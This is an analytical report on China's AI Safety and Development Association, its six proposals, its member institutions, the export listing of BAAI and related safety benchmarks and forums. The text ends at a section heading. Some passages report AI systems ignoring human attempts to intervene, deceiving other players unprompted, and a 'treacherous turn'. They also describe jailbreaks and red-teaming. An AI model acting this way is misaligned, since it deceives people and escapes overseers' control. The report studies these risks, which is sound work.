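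The names could easily lead a reader of English sources to take Zeng's network of June 2024, the anonymous website and CnAISDA for three separate bodies, or for a single one. Only the Chinese name links the website to CnAISDA, and it does not prove that the same people were behind both.

### The six proposals

At the launch the association presented a document titled *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development*. It begins by observing that many countries have set up safety institutes, and calls on institutes, international organisations, companies and individuals to cooperate under "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The proposals are:

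1. Build a global framework for AI safety, with the UN as the central platform for consultation and safety institutes leading dialogue on common risks.
2. Cooperate against disinformation and against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who use AI.
3. Reach a scientific consensus on the main risks and on red lines, and agree on early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence.
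4. Share information about safety standards, regulation and research among governments, companies and research institutions.
5. Improve safety technology through international research networks and expert panels that assess global risks.
6. Ask the leading AI countries to help others to govern AI, for example with infrastructure and platforms for safety testing.

The proposal on catastrophic and existential risks is the most striking, because the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only "catastrophic" harm, and the members of the UN Advisory Body, Zeng included, had barely discussed extinction five months earlier. A red line is a limit that no developer should cross, such as building a system that can copy itself without permission. An early warning threshold is a measurable level short of that limit at which a developer or government has to act, such as a certain score on a test of whether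 a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The association did not define any threshold, say who would measure it or describe what should happen when a system reached it, so the thresholds are only statements of intent. The Chinese version is even vaguer and differs from the English in other places. The translations in the right-hand column are literal.

| Subject | English version | Chinese version |
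|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or existential risks | "set early warning thresholds" for such systems | Give early warning of such systems |
| False information | Combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Combat the making and spreading of false information |
| Expert panels | "risk identification and assessment" | Risk identification, testing and evaluation |
| Help for other countries | For "AI-developing nations", to build "AI governance capabilities" | For developing countries, to improve AI *anquan* governance |

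The most important difference is that the Chinese text omits the word "threshold". An official can give early warning of a dangerous system without deciding beforehand how dangerous it has to be, so the Chinese text commits its readers to less. It is also closer to what Chinese diplomats were already saying, since Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked the Security Council in 2023 for systems to warn of AI risks. But the Chinese text is stronger on expert panels, because it calls for them to test systems as well as assess them. Since each text is stronger in some places, the differences suggest loose translation more than an attempt to soften the text for Chinese readers. In the passage on safety technology, the English text also translates *anquan* as "safety" in one sentence and "security" in the next.

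The association proposed roles for both the UN and the safety institutes, whereas the UN's own Advisory Body had approved of the institutes but left them out of its recommendations. Beijing usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, where every country has a seat, but Singer and colleagues see the association as a sign that Beijing will also use other channels. A sensible division of labour might be for the institutes to test models and agree on methods, and for governments to discuss the results at the UN. Cass-Beggs gave the best argument for this at the launch. He said that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends mostly on the few countries that build it, and that a network of institutes could be the foundation for wider governance.

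Most countries have no safety institute, so they would be consulting at the UN about risks that a small group had measured, which is close to what developing countries complain about. Testing platforms for developing countries would help, but the association did not say who should pay for them. The institutes' role would also have been easier to take seriously if the association had offered to run some joint tests itself. In the text, the association urges and encourages others but promises nothing about its own work.

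The same proposal on the global framework aims to ensure that the international community "is able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" or, in the Chinese text, has "the means to curb" them. If meant seriously, this goes beyond anything the Advisory Body recommended, because someone would need the power to stop a company from releasing or running a model.

It is also hard to reconcile with Chinese practice. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied it. Fu defended open models in Paris that week, arguing that outsiders can find and fix their flaws. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the stage with her, accepted that openness makes problems easier to spot but worried that criminals would misuse the models. Both can be right about most models. For a model that could help cause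 a catastrophe, Bengio's objection is stronger, because finding the flaw after release would be too late. A threshold that developers had to check before publishing would deal with this problem, which is another reason to regret that the association left its thresholds undefined.

### Why the state backed it

One reading is that Beijing wanted to join conversations that were taking place without it. Singer and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". There is good evidence for it. The association launched abroad, at a summit, three months after China's absence from San Francisco. It had an English website but no Chinese one. Its stated purpose is to represent China, and the state is not known to have given it money for research. Fu's reply to the question about a Chinese safety institute and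 Xue's introduction both stressed international dialogue.

If the association was meant to win China a seat in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the timing was unlucky. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The director of the US AI Safety Institute, which chaired the Network, had resigned soon after the change of president. The United States had committed $11 million to the Network, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration was dismantling.

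The other reading is that Chinese leaders had begun to worry about catastrophic risks and wanted a body that understood them. The founders were worried. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems, and Zeng had told the Security Council about the risk of extinction. It is harder to show that the leadership shared their concern before February 2025. The best evidence is the Third Plenum's goal of a supervision system for AI *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", and the state's willingness to let the association use the word "existential" in China's name.

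Clearer signals came after the launch. In March 2025 China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, compared AI development to opening Pandora's box. In April the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. Its readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

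They may be, but the evidence is weak. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 Shanghai conference identifies the expert who briefed the Politburo in April as Zheng Nanning, who is not among the association's leaders named by AI Frontiers. Zheng also warned at the conference about losing control of AI systems that improve themselves, so the leadership may have heard similar warnings from someone other than those leaders. And statements made in April cannot explain a decision that officials had made by February.

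The association's lack of staff and money is the strongest argument that officials were not worried about AI, but it is not decisive. China already had organisations that tested models, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A worried government could reasonably leave the testing to them and use the association for talks abroad, which is roughly how Fu described its role. The network also let officials include most of the rival domestic groups without ranking them.

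The two readings are compatible if the founders' motives are separated from the state's. The founders were worried about catastrophic risk and wanted to cooperate with foreign colleagues. The state wanted to be present where AI safety was under discussion, and foreigners already knew and trusted the founders. Backing them required little of it. The supervision system that the party promised at the Third Plenum is a better measure of official concern, and by October 2025 the government had not given CnAISDA that supervisory role.

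## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a member

BAAI joined CnAISDA in February 2025 with a record of bringing together Chinese and foreign researchers who worry about extreme risks from AI. The first clear sign that China might set up a safety institute had come eight months earlier, at a BAAI conference.

### The June 2024 panel

BAAI's yearly conference is one of the main AI events in China. It included a safety forum in 2023 and 2024, and speakers over the two years included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to Elmgren and Guest's survey, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the topics included "scalable oversight", or helping people judge the work of AI systems that they could not check unaided. Speakers also discussed responsible scaling policies, under which a developer tests its models for severe risks and adds safeguards to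 match.

At the 2024 conference, Chinese and Western participants discussed AI safety on a panel. Several Chinese panellists responded to comments from Max Tegmark, who later spoke at the association's launch in Paris, and others with enthusiasm for a possible Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues, who report the exchange, do not name or quote these panellists. They write that until then there had been no immediate sign that China might create one.

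Without the panellists' names, it is hard to tell how much of the enthusiasm came from BAAI itself. If they were BAAI managers, the exchange would suggest that BAAI wanted an institute and perhaps hoped to host it. If they were professors from elsewhere, BAAI only provided the venue.

The conference also gave BAAI a way to bring AI executives together, which the association lacked. A photograph in The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) shows BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, discussing artificial general intelligence in June 2024 with the chief executives of the Chinese AI developers Baichuan, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and ModelBest. No company is a member of CnAISDA, so BAAI's ability to bring these executives together could be useful to the association. There is no evidence that the association has asked BAAI to do so.

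### BAAI's people and the association's ideas

BAAI's most likely influence on the association's ideas dates from March 2024, when it co-hosted the second International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. At these dialogues, scientists from China and Western countries agree on joint statements about the risks of AI.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, names Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both later leading figures in CnAISDA, among the participants. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and his successor, Huang Tiejun, also took part. The participants called for red lines in AI development to prevent catastrophic and existential risks.

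Eleven months later, CnAISDA's launch document also proposed red lines and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks". The document probably drew on the dialogues, since some of the same people were involved. The similarity is weaker evidence of BAAI's own influence, because Yao, one of the main conveners of the dialogues, could have brought the ideas himself.

Elmgren and Guest found that people from BAAI had signed the joint statements from all of the first three International Dialogues on AI Safety. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Wang as a signatory of both the Beijing statement and the Venice statement from later in 2024.

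BAAI is much less visible in the association. AI Frontiers named six of the association's listed experts, and none of them is known to have worked at BAAI when it joined, though another listed expert may have. Of the six, Zeng Yi has the closest link, having once directed a BAAI centre. Singer and colleagues profile Zeng and three people from Tsinghua who helped to build the association. It is unclear whether anyone has spoken for BAAI at an association event.

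BAAI has a more definite role in the China Cyberspace Security Association's committee on AI *anquan* governance. The association set up the committee in October 2023, sixteen months before CnAISDA existed, with 58 founding organisations, including BAAI. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that Huang became a vice chairman, under a chairman from the National Internet Emergency Response Center. BAAI is not known to hold a comparable office in CnAISDA. The committee covers the security of large language models, content, data, privacy and intellectual property. It later released a collection of Chinese text that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes as the first to be officially promoted by the state.

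BAAI has also contributed to at least three national standards, two of them on the general requirements and evaluation of large models. Its vice president and chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, chairs an international working group on evaluating large language models at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards.

### How BAAI tests for safety

BAAI already had its own open-source platform for testing models, FlagEval. It mostly measures ability, such as how well a model understands or reasons about a text, but one group of tests covers "safety and values". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, counted a BAAI evaluation among China's relevant testing efforts at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024.

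One FlagEval category covers whether a model produces content that someone could use in a cyberattack. In a simple test of this kind, a tester makes many requests for harmful programs, such as one that steals passwords. A refusal counts as safe and working code counts as a failure, and the score is the share of requests that end in failure. Elmgren and Guest describe FlagEval's categories but do not report any model's score, so it is hard to say how strict the tests are or whether any developer changed a model because of them. Singer and colleagues also caution that the quality of the evaluations by CnAISDA's members is sometimes unclear.

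Other categories check whether a model helps with crimes or reveals private information. British or American testers would recognise these as safety tests, but not the categories for content that is "harmful to the national image" or that "maliciously slanders the CCP". A model could get a good average score by being politically careful while still helping criminals, so a foreign institute would need separate results for each category before it could use them.

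When Elmgren and Guest examined FlagEval in 2024, it had no tests of whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control. Such tests might measure how persuasive a model is, or whether it can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. Elmgren and Guest knew of no safety institute developing such tests except the British one, so FlagEval's lack of them was normal by the standard of safety institutes.

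It is still surprising, because BAAI's dean, Huang, had written about the danger. In 2021 he co-authored *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, though he did not give BAAI as his affiliation. Elmgren and Guest rank it among the most detailed academic papers in Chinese on how AI might escape control. He and his co-authors pointed out that an AI system with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. They also discussed the "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys people only until they can no longer switch it off.

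Huang and his co-authors proposed making AI systems easier to interpret, standardising parts of development and using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values. These proposals are for building safer systems and would not tell a tester whether an existing model is dangerous. They also tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers think a system could escape control without being conscious, although Elmgren and Guest suggest that the two sides may partly disagree about what "conscious" means. If Bengio is right, testers can start with abilities such as self-copying, but if Huang and his co-authors are right, testers would have to look for consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure.

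BAAI has expanded its testing since it joined the association. In May 2026 Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) reported that BAAI and several Chinese institutions had launched the FlagSafe platform. It combines research on attacking models to find their weaknesses, defending them, and examining their internal workings, which is known as "white-box" work. White-box work could help with loss of control, since a model that hides its intentions in its answers might reveal them in its internal calculations. Many researchers hope this will work, but the platform's launch does not show that BAAI can do it.

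The project's named partners are Peking University, three other universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of these, only Peking University is a member of CnAISDA. The partners do not include the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, the CnAISDA members with the most similar testing work. This suggests that BAAI chose partners through its older academic connections.

### Red-teaming with Singapore

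Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. They probably meant a challenge that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which funds the country's safety institute, ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 participants from nine countries tested four large language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages.

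The choice of languages mattered because a developer may train a model to avoid an offensive stereotype in English but overlook the same stereotype in another language. People who know the language and the local prejudices are better able to find it, which is also why a Chinese partner was useful.

BAAI did not need the association for this work. If Singer and colleagues meant the 2024 challenge, that challenge ended about two months before CnAISDA launched, and BAAI cooperated under its own name. Bias is also easy for institutes from different countries to work on together, because a test for stereotypes does not reveal how to make a weapon. The example is therefore weak evidence of whether Singapore would work with BAAI on the risks of cyberattacks or pathogens.

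IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) lists Concordia AI, not BAAI, as the Chinese partner in the latest round, which also looked for applications that leak data. IMDA does not explain the choice. It may have changed partners because Concordia specialises in convening people on AI safety, or because BAAI was busy or had become politically awkward.

### What the Entity List restricts

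Any awkwardness over BAAI's membership would come from its being on the US Entity List since March 2025. The listing requires a licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technical information covered by American export rules, even from outside the United States. It does not freeze BAAI's money or forbid anyone to meet its staff.

| What a foreign partner might do | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
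| Discuss published research with BAAI staff at a workshop | Generally none |
| Use tests that BAAI has published, or read its results | Generally none |
| Explain an unpublished American testing method to BAAI staff | May need a licence, since sharing technical information can count as an export |
| Send BAAI American chips or unpublished American software | Needs a licence, even if the sender is outside the United States |

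The entry names BAAI, not CnAISDA, so it does not restrict dealings with the other seven members. But the rules would still apply if a partner sent something to CnAISDA knowing that it was meant for BAAI.

The restriction matters most for safety institutes' most sensitive work. They keep some of their tests secret, because a published list of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make it, and a developer could train a model to pass a published test. Yet published material is the easiest for a partner to share with BAAI. A British institute could probably share a method it had developed entirely by itself, but its lawyers would first have to check the method for American technology. That check might lead the institute to choose another Chinese partner.

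Most of the evidence that the listing had an effect consists of predictions. In April 2025 The Wire China reported that it was "set to make it harder" for countries to work together on AI's risks. Singer and colleagues wrote two months later that it "could erect further barriers" to dealings with the association's members. They already saw minimal American interest in working with the association, since policymakers feared improving China's military technology and some members of Congress wanted to restrict joint AI research. The listing may therefore have deterred few American partners from working with BAAI. It is more likely to have discouraged institutes in countries such as Singapore and Britain that talk to both sides. No official in those countries has said that it did, and Singapore's change of partner is not enough to show it.

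A related problem arose in 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology and several other scientific groups announced boycotts of a leading AI conference in late March, after its organisers barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. Xinhua does not name the conference, the list or any barred institution.

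Whether the ban covered BAAI depends on which US list it used. BAAI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. The Treasury keeps a separate list of people and organisations with which Americans may not do business at all. A ban based on the Entity List would have covered BAAI's researchers, but one based on the Treasury's list might not have. There is no known evidence that the organisers turned away a paper from BAAI.

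The dispute still shows that a listing can have effects beyond its legal terms if organisers apply it to activities such as submitting papers. In April, 16 Chinese scientific societies responded with an initiative that opposed "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles" and made safety a baseline requirement for AI research. But researchers who cannot submit papers have fewer chances to discuss safety with foreign colleagues.

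### A new label for existing work

Membership seems to have changed little of what BAAI does. Its safety forums, its part in the dialogues and its work on standards all came before the association. In 2024, when there was no Chinese network for BAAI to join, IAPS recommended it to foreign institutes mainly as a partner for international cooperation.

There has since been little sign that the association has used that strength. According to Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Safe AI Forum hosted the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety in Shanghai in July 2025. The two Shanghai institutes are also members of CnAISDA, but BAAI was not a host. The location is enough to explain this, since local institutes are the natural hosts, so BAAI's absence from the list of hosts does not show that the American listing had pushed it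 aside.

The association has published no duties for its members, and BAAI is not known to have given the association money or staff. Singer and colleagues expect the association's real influence to come through the greater standing of its members, which could include private advice with no public record. BAAI may have gained from that. But FlagSafe, its largest known safety project since joining, is the kind of work BAAI was already doing, and the American listing has made such work with foreign institutes harder.

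## The Institute of Automation as a member, and the absence of Beijing-AISI

The Institute of Automation's place on the association's list is harder to explain than BAAI's. Zeng Yi works there and has headed Beijing-AISI since it opened in September 2024, yet CnAISDA's website listed the institute but not Beijing-AISI as a member. DigiChina noticed the omission a few days before the launch but offered no reason for it, and the founders have not publicly explained it.

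### What Beijing-AISI does

Beijing Normal University, one of Beijing-AISI's partners, describes the institute's tasks as building a framework for AI safety, connecting research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight, and studying long-term risks. The institute is also meant to "amplify China's voice", so it had an international role from the start. Zeng took up that role within weeks of the institute's opening. He signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) as its director and also listed his UN, UNESCO and WHO roles.

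The institute's most substantial published work is a set of safety tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance) and Qwen (from Alibaba). Of its 20 test areas, seven cover basic safety (such as privacy and help with crime), five cover newer risks (including loss of control), and eight cover particular industries.

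The main measure of basic safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The researchers made the requests directly, then repeated them using five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to trick a model past its safeguards. Llama models looked robust to the direct requests, but jailbreaks raised their attack success rates by between several times and orders of magnitude.

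Claude models did best overall, with DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. The ranking is relative, so it doesn't show whether any of the models is safe enough to release. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek tuned for long chains of reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that better reasoning tends to reduce safety. But DeepSeek may have given the Speciale version less safety training, and a comparison of two models cannot show which is the cause.

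Nearly all the models did well on basic and industrial safety and much worse on newer risks. When carrying out tasks on their own, some pursued their goal and ignored human attempts to intervene. In strategic games, models deceived other players without being told to. Beijing-AISI's tests therefore cover loss of control, which BAAI's FlagEval left out in 2024. Unlike FlagEval, Beijing-AISI has no category for insults to the party or the country among its six categories of harmful content. A foreign safety institute could therefore use more of its results unchanged.

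### The same researchers under several names

Beijing-AISI and the Institute of Automation share most of the people who did this work. The benchmark paper has 21 authors, 17 of whom list both institutes as affiliations. Three do not list the Institute of Automation, but two of them, Lu Enmeng and Fan Jinyu, appear on the staff list of Zeng's ethics centre as research engineers at the institute. Only one author lists Beijing-AISI alone.

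A paper led by Zeng's group draws on his students and staff, so it may understate how many people Beijing-AISI employs separately. Beijing-AISI's work with companies, for example, need not involve the Institute of Automation. In research, though, the two look like one group.

Twenty of the 21 authors also list the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which Zeng founded and directs. "Superalignment" means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people act in line with human intentions. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University are its founding partners. The laboratory has more than 50 researchers in fields that include AI, psychology, brain science and ethics.

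The laboratory wants to combine two ways of controlling such systems. In one, people or other systems supervise and correct an AI from outside. In the other, the AI's internal workings lead it to behave well, presumably without constant checking. The internal approach addresses Zeng's worry at the Security Council that superintelligence would have no reason to protect people. It is also why the laboratory needs psychologists. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* names one, Liu Chao, as deputy director. The profile sets out aims and does not claim that either method works yet.

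Beijing unveiled the laboratory on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, as one of seven municipal laboratories in a "collaborative innovation matrix" for AI safety. This was less than seven weeks after the association's launch in Paris, so the city was evidently still building its own safety programme after the national network appeared.

### Why the association left it out

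BAAI is on the association's list even though the city of Beijing created it and classes it, like Beijing-AISI, as a "new-type" research institution. This weakens the simplest explanation for Beijing-AISI's absence, which is that the association is national and Beijing-AISI is municipal.

Beijing-AISI's age may have counted against it, since it was only five months old and BAAI had existed for more than six years. Still, the founders did not require every member to have a record in AI safety. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five bodies to foreign institutes, and neither Beijing-AISI nor the Institute of Automation was among them.

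The Institute of Automation also offered a link to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to which it belongs. In the organisers' account of the Paris launch, the Institute for AI International Governance listed the academy itself as the member, whereas the website listed the Institute of Automation. If the founders wanted the academy in the network, one of its own institutes could represent it in a way that a city institute could not.

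Rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai is another possible motive for the omission, since DigiChina found that the association had left out both cities' safety bodies. Admitting only the Beijing body, which has "AISI" in its name, would have looked like a victory for Beijing, and admitting both would have left the two cities' institutes competing inside the network. But Zeng and his deputy at Beijing-AISI, Wei Kai, are among the association's listed experts, so if the founders objected to the Beijing bid, they did not exclude the people who ran it.

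The best-supported explanation is that the founders listed established parent institutions and treated their offshoots as already represented. This also explains the Shanghai omission, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member, helped create the Shanghai laboratory. Beijing Normal University names itself, Peking University, Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as Beijing-AISI's research partners. The other four are all in the association, the academy through the Institute of Automation. The founders did not apply the principle strictly, since they listed BAAI separately although several other members sponsor it.

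This explains why the founders lost little by leaving out Beijing-AISI, but it does not show that they left it out for that reason. They could also have done so to avoid choosing between two cities. Evidence of how they chose the members, such as minutes or an interview, would be needed to establish the reason.

### Whether the omission has been repaired

As of July 2026, the Institute for AI International Governance still named only the original eight member institutions, and Beijing-AISI was not among them. Its account introduces them with "including", so the list may not be complete. But it would be odd for a description of China's AI safety network to omit an institute with Beijing-AISI's name if it were a member.

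The omission may matter more because Zeng's listed employer has changed. In November 2025, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* listed him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. A year later, the conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) listed him under Beijing-AISI and the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University, another Beijing university, and did not mention the academy.

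It is unclear whether Zeng has left the Institute of Automation or only taken an additional post and chosen to list that instead. He still listed the institute as an affiliation on the benchmark paper in February 2026. Neither of the two institutions now listed beside his name belongs to the association, so if he has left, the Institute of Automation may no longer represent his group there.

### Zeng's own standing

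The association lists Zeng as an expert, and AI Frontiers counted him among the association's leaders, but there is no evidence that he holds an office there.

Zeng has not been prominent at the association's events either. The organisers named eight participants at the Paris launch and four speakers at the Shanghai workshop in July 2026, and he was not among them. They said that experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended in Paris, but did not name any. Three of the Shanghai speakers were from Tsinghua and one was from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Frontiers describes several association panels at the July 2025 conference in Shanghai without naming the speakers, so Zeng may have spoken there.

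Zeng does not seem to use the association as a credential. His biography for the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025, two months after the launch, listed his other Beijing posts and his UN roles but not CnAISDA. If he considered himself a leader of China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, he would have had good reason to mention it to that audience. His role is probably more to lend the association his reputation than to manage it.

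### AIR Net

Zeng has a more active role in the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which he chairs with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The network started at a conference in Beijing on 28 and 29 October 2025, with the support of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which works in the countries of China's Belt and Road programme.

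Beijing Normal University's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network on AI Development* mentions participants from China, Britain, Switzerland, New Zealand, Russia, Brazil, Thailand, Romania, Greece and UNESCO. However, of the 30 experts listed besides the co-chairs and advisers, 22 work in mainland China or Hong Kong, and 11 work at institutions that belong to CnAISDA. Wei Kai and Xu Wei of Tsinghua are experts in both networks. Xue Lan, one of the association's main public figures, is an adviser to AIR Net.

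AIR Net's first product was a joint statement on the duties of researchers, which Beijing Normal University reproduces. These duties are to pursue several approaches to AI, warn of ethical risks early, bring evidence to policymakers and help the public understand the technology. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control, although both chairs study extreme risks.

The statement calls on researchers to be "neutral" and also to take part in making policy. These aims can conflict. A researcher who advises a ministry may learn that it has ignored a serious danger, and the statement does not discuss whether the researcher should then speak publicly. Zeng has advised China's science ministry since 2019, so he could face this question himself.

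### The World Internet Conference programme

The World Internet Conference gives Zeng access to companies and to the main regulator, neither of which belongs to the association. It became an international organisation in 2022 and is based in Beijing, and its founders include Alibaba and Tencent. AI Safety in China describes the organisation's annual conference as China's highest-profile forum on governing cyberspace and says the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises it.

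Zeng co-chairs its AI committee and, again with Ó hÉigeartaigh, leads the committee's programme on AI safety and governance. An undated World Internet Conference list names 24 member organisations in the programme, including Alibaba, Tencent, Lenovo, China's three big telecommunications companies and the websites of state media. The AI developer MiniMax is an observer. The invited experts include Zhang Linghan and Jimena Viveros, who sat on the UN Advisory Body with Zeng. Zeng may already have known Zhang, but the UN post probably helped him recruit Viveros.

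The programme has produced two reports. More than 30 experts discussed a draft of the first, in person and online, at a seminar in September 2025 (China Daily, 2025). The finished report came out in November. According to AI Safety in China, it warned of risks to "even human survival" and called for shared testing tools, early warning across borders and international emergency procedures that would let governments suspend dangerous experiments and stop developers from deploying a model.

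That is more specific than the association's launch document, which called for limits on dangerous models without describing how to impose them. The association wanted safety institutes to lead dialogue on common risks, whereas Zeng and his co-authors complained that only a few countries took part in cross-border tests and wanted a UN-centred system that included more of them. So an expert listed by the association was partly criticising the kind of small group the association hoped to join.

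It is uncertain how much officials noticed the report. AI Safety in China thought it could influence the Cyberspace Administration, but found that official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. The same month CAICT, a member of both the association and the programme, rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Wei Kai, Zeng's deputy at Beijing-AISI, directs CAICT's AI research institute.

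Beijing-AISI helped to organise a symposium on 20 March 2026 to prepare the second report. More than 50 people took part, including some from the OECD, UNESCO and the UN's intellectual property agency (World Internet Conference, 2026). The finished report, dated November 2026, treats misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks. It describes the possible triggers of a catastrophe as too poorly understood and recommends "forward-looking assessment". These priorities are closer to CAICT's than those in the 2025 report were, although the new report also calls for developers to set capability thresholds before deployment and to keep the ability to shut systems down.

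They also used 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries were prepared to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries, at most seven, had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. They state that their conclusions do not represent any institution or country. An association that claims to represent China would find it much harder to publish an assessment of other governments.

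### What the Institute of Automation gains

Zeng's platforms overlap in membership, but they differ in who supports them and whom they reach.

| Platform | Support | Zeng's role | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Government support of an unclear kind | Listed expert | A link to China's official counterpart to foreign safety institutes |
| Beijing-AISI | City of Beijing | Dean | A body that can publish safety tests under its own name |
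| Key Laboratory | Institute of Automation, with two universities | Founding director | More than 50 researchers from several fields |
| AIR Net | Alliance of International Science Organizations | Co-chair | Academic partners abroad, including in Brazil and Russia |
| World Internet Conference programme | World Internet Conference | Co-lead | Contact with companies and with the main AI regulator |

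The Institute of Automation shares in these advantages mostly through its staff. Zhao Feifei, a researcher there, for example, co-led the Beijing-AISI benchmark and sits on AIR Net's expert group. One project can add to the reputation of several organisations, and the benchmark paper credits five. The institute also has another channel if one closes. A foreign government that avoids CnAISDA because the association claims to represent China may still let its academics join AIR Net.

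These platforms have people in common, though foreign readers can easily mistake them for independent sources of opinion. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-leads both AIR Net and the World Internet Conference programme, and he is a collaborating fellow of Zeng's ethics centre at the Institute of Automation. Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich is a fellow of the centre and has been an expert in both AIR Net and the conference programme. Agreement between an AIR Net statement and a World Internet Conference report is weak evidence of wide international support, because some of the same people wrote or advised on both.

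Most of these connections also belong to Zeng personally. The writing group for the 2026 report had eleven members. Five, including Zeng, appeared under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI, four under the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, two under the World Internet Conference, and none under the Institute of Automation. If Zeng has moved, the Institute of Automation will keep its place in CnAISDA but may lose much of its influence on the other platforms.

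## What the association has done, compared with other safety institutes

CnAISDA did little in public under its own name, though Zeng Yi's group published tests and reports under other names. The association ran a large open session at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025 and a closed workshop there in 2026. It may do more than it announces, since it publishes little and held the workshop in private.

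| Date | Occasion | The association's known part |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Launch and six proposals |
| July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Ran a plenary and several panels; reissued company safety commitments |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | None under its own name |
| July 2026 | Founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization | None |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Ran a closed workshop |
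| May to November 2026 | US-China talks on AI | None |

### The safety plenary of July 2025

CnAISDA organised one of the two plenary sessions on the first day of the 2025 conference, a three-hour session on development and safety. According to AI Safety in China, which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI publishes, none of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety before.

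An executive vice mayor of Shanghai, Wu Wei, opened the session. Huo Fupeng, the director of an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, confirmed there that the association had government support. This was a real endorsement but a modest one, because he runs a centre rather than the commission itself.

The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and the heads of two member institutions, CAICT and CCID. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. His view matters more than most because CAICT tests models and helps write standards. Later that year, CAICT gave loss of control a lower priority, which is consistent with his concern about misuse.

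According to AI Frontiers, the association's panels covered more technical subjects, including verification (ways to check that a developer or country is keeping an agreement) and the risk from many AI agents acting at once. Many in the audience were probably hearing about these ideas for the first time.

Hinton and Bengio also gave keynote speeches at the conference's main forum, so the audience would have heard warnings about AI without the association. The association added a separate session on the subject, with officials on stage. That was a respectable result for a body with no staff, and it depended on the standing of founders such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

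### The company commitments

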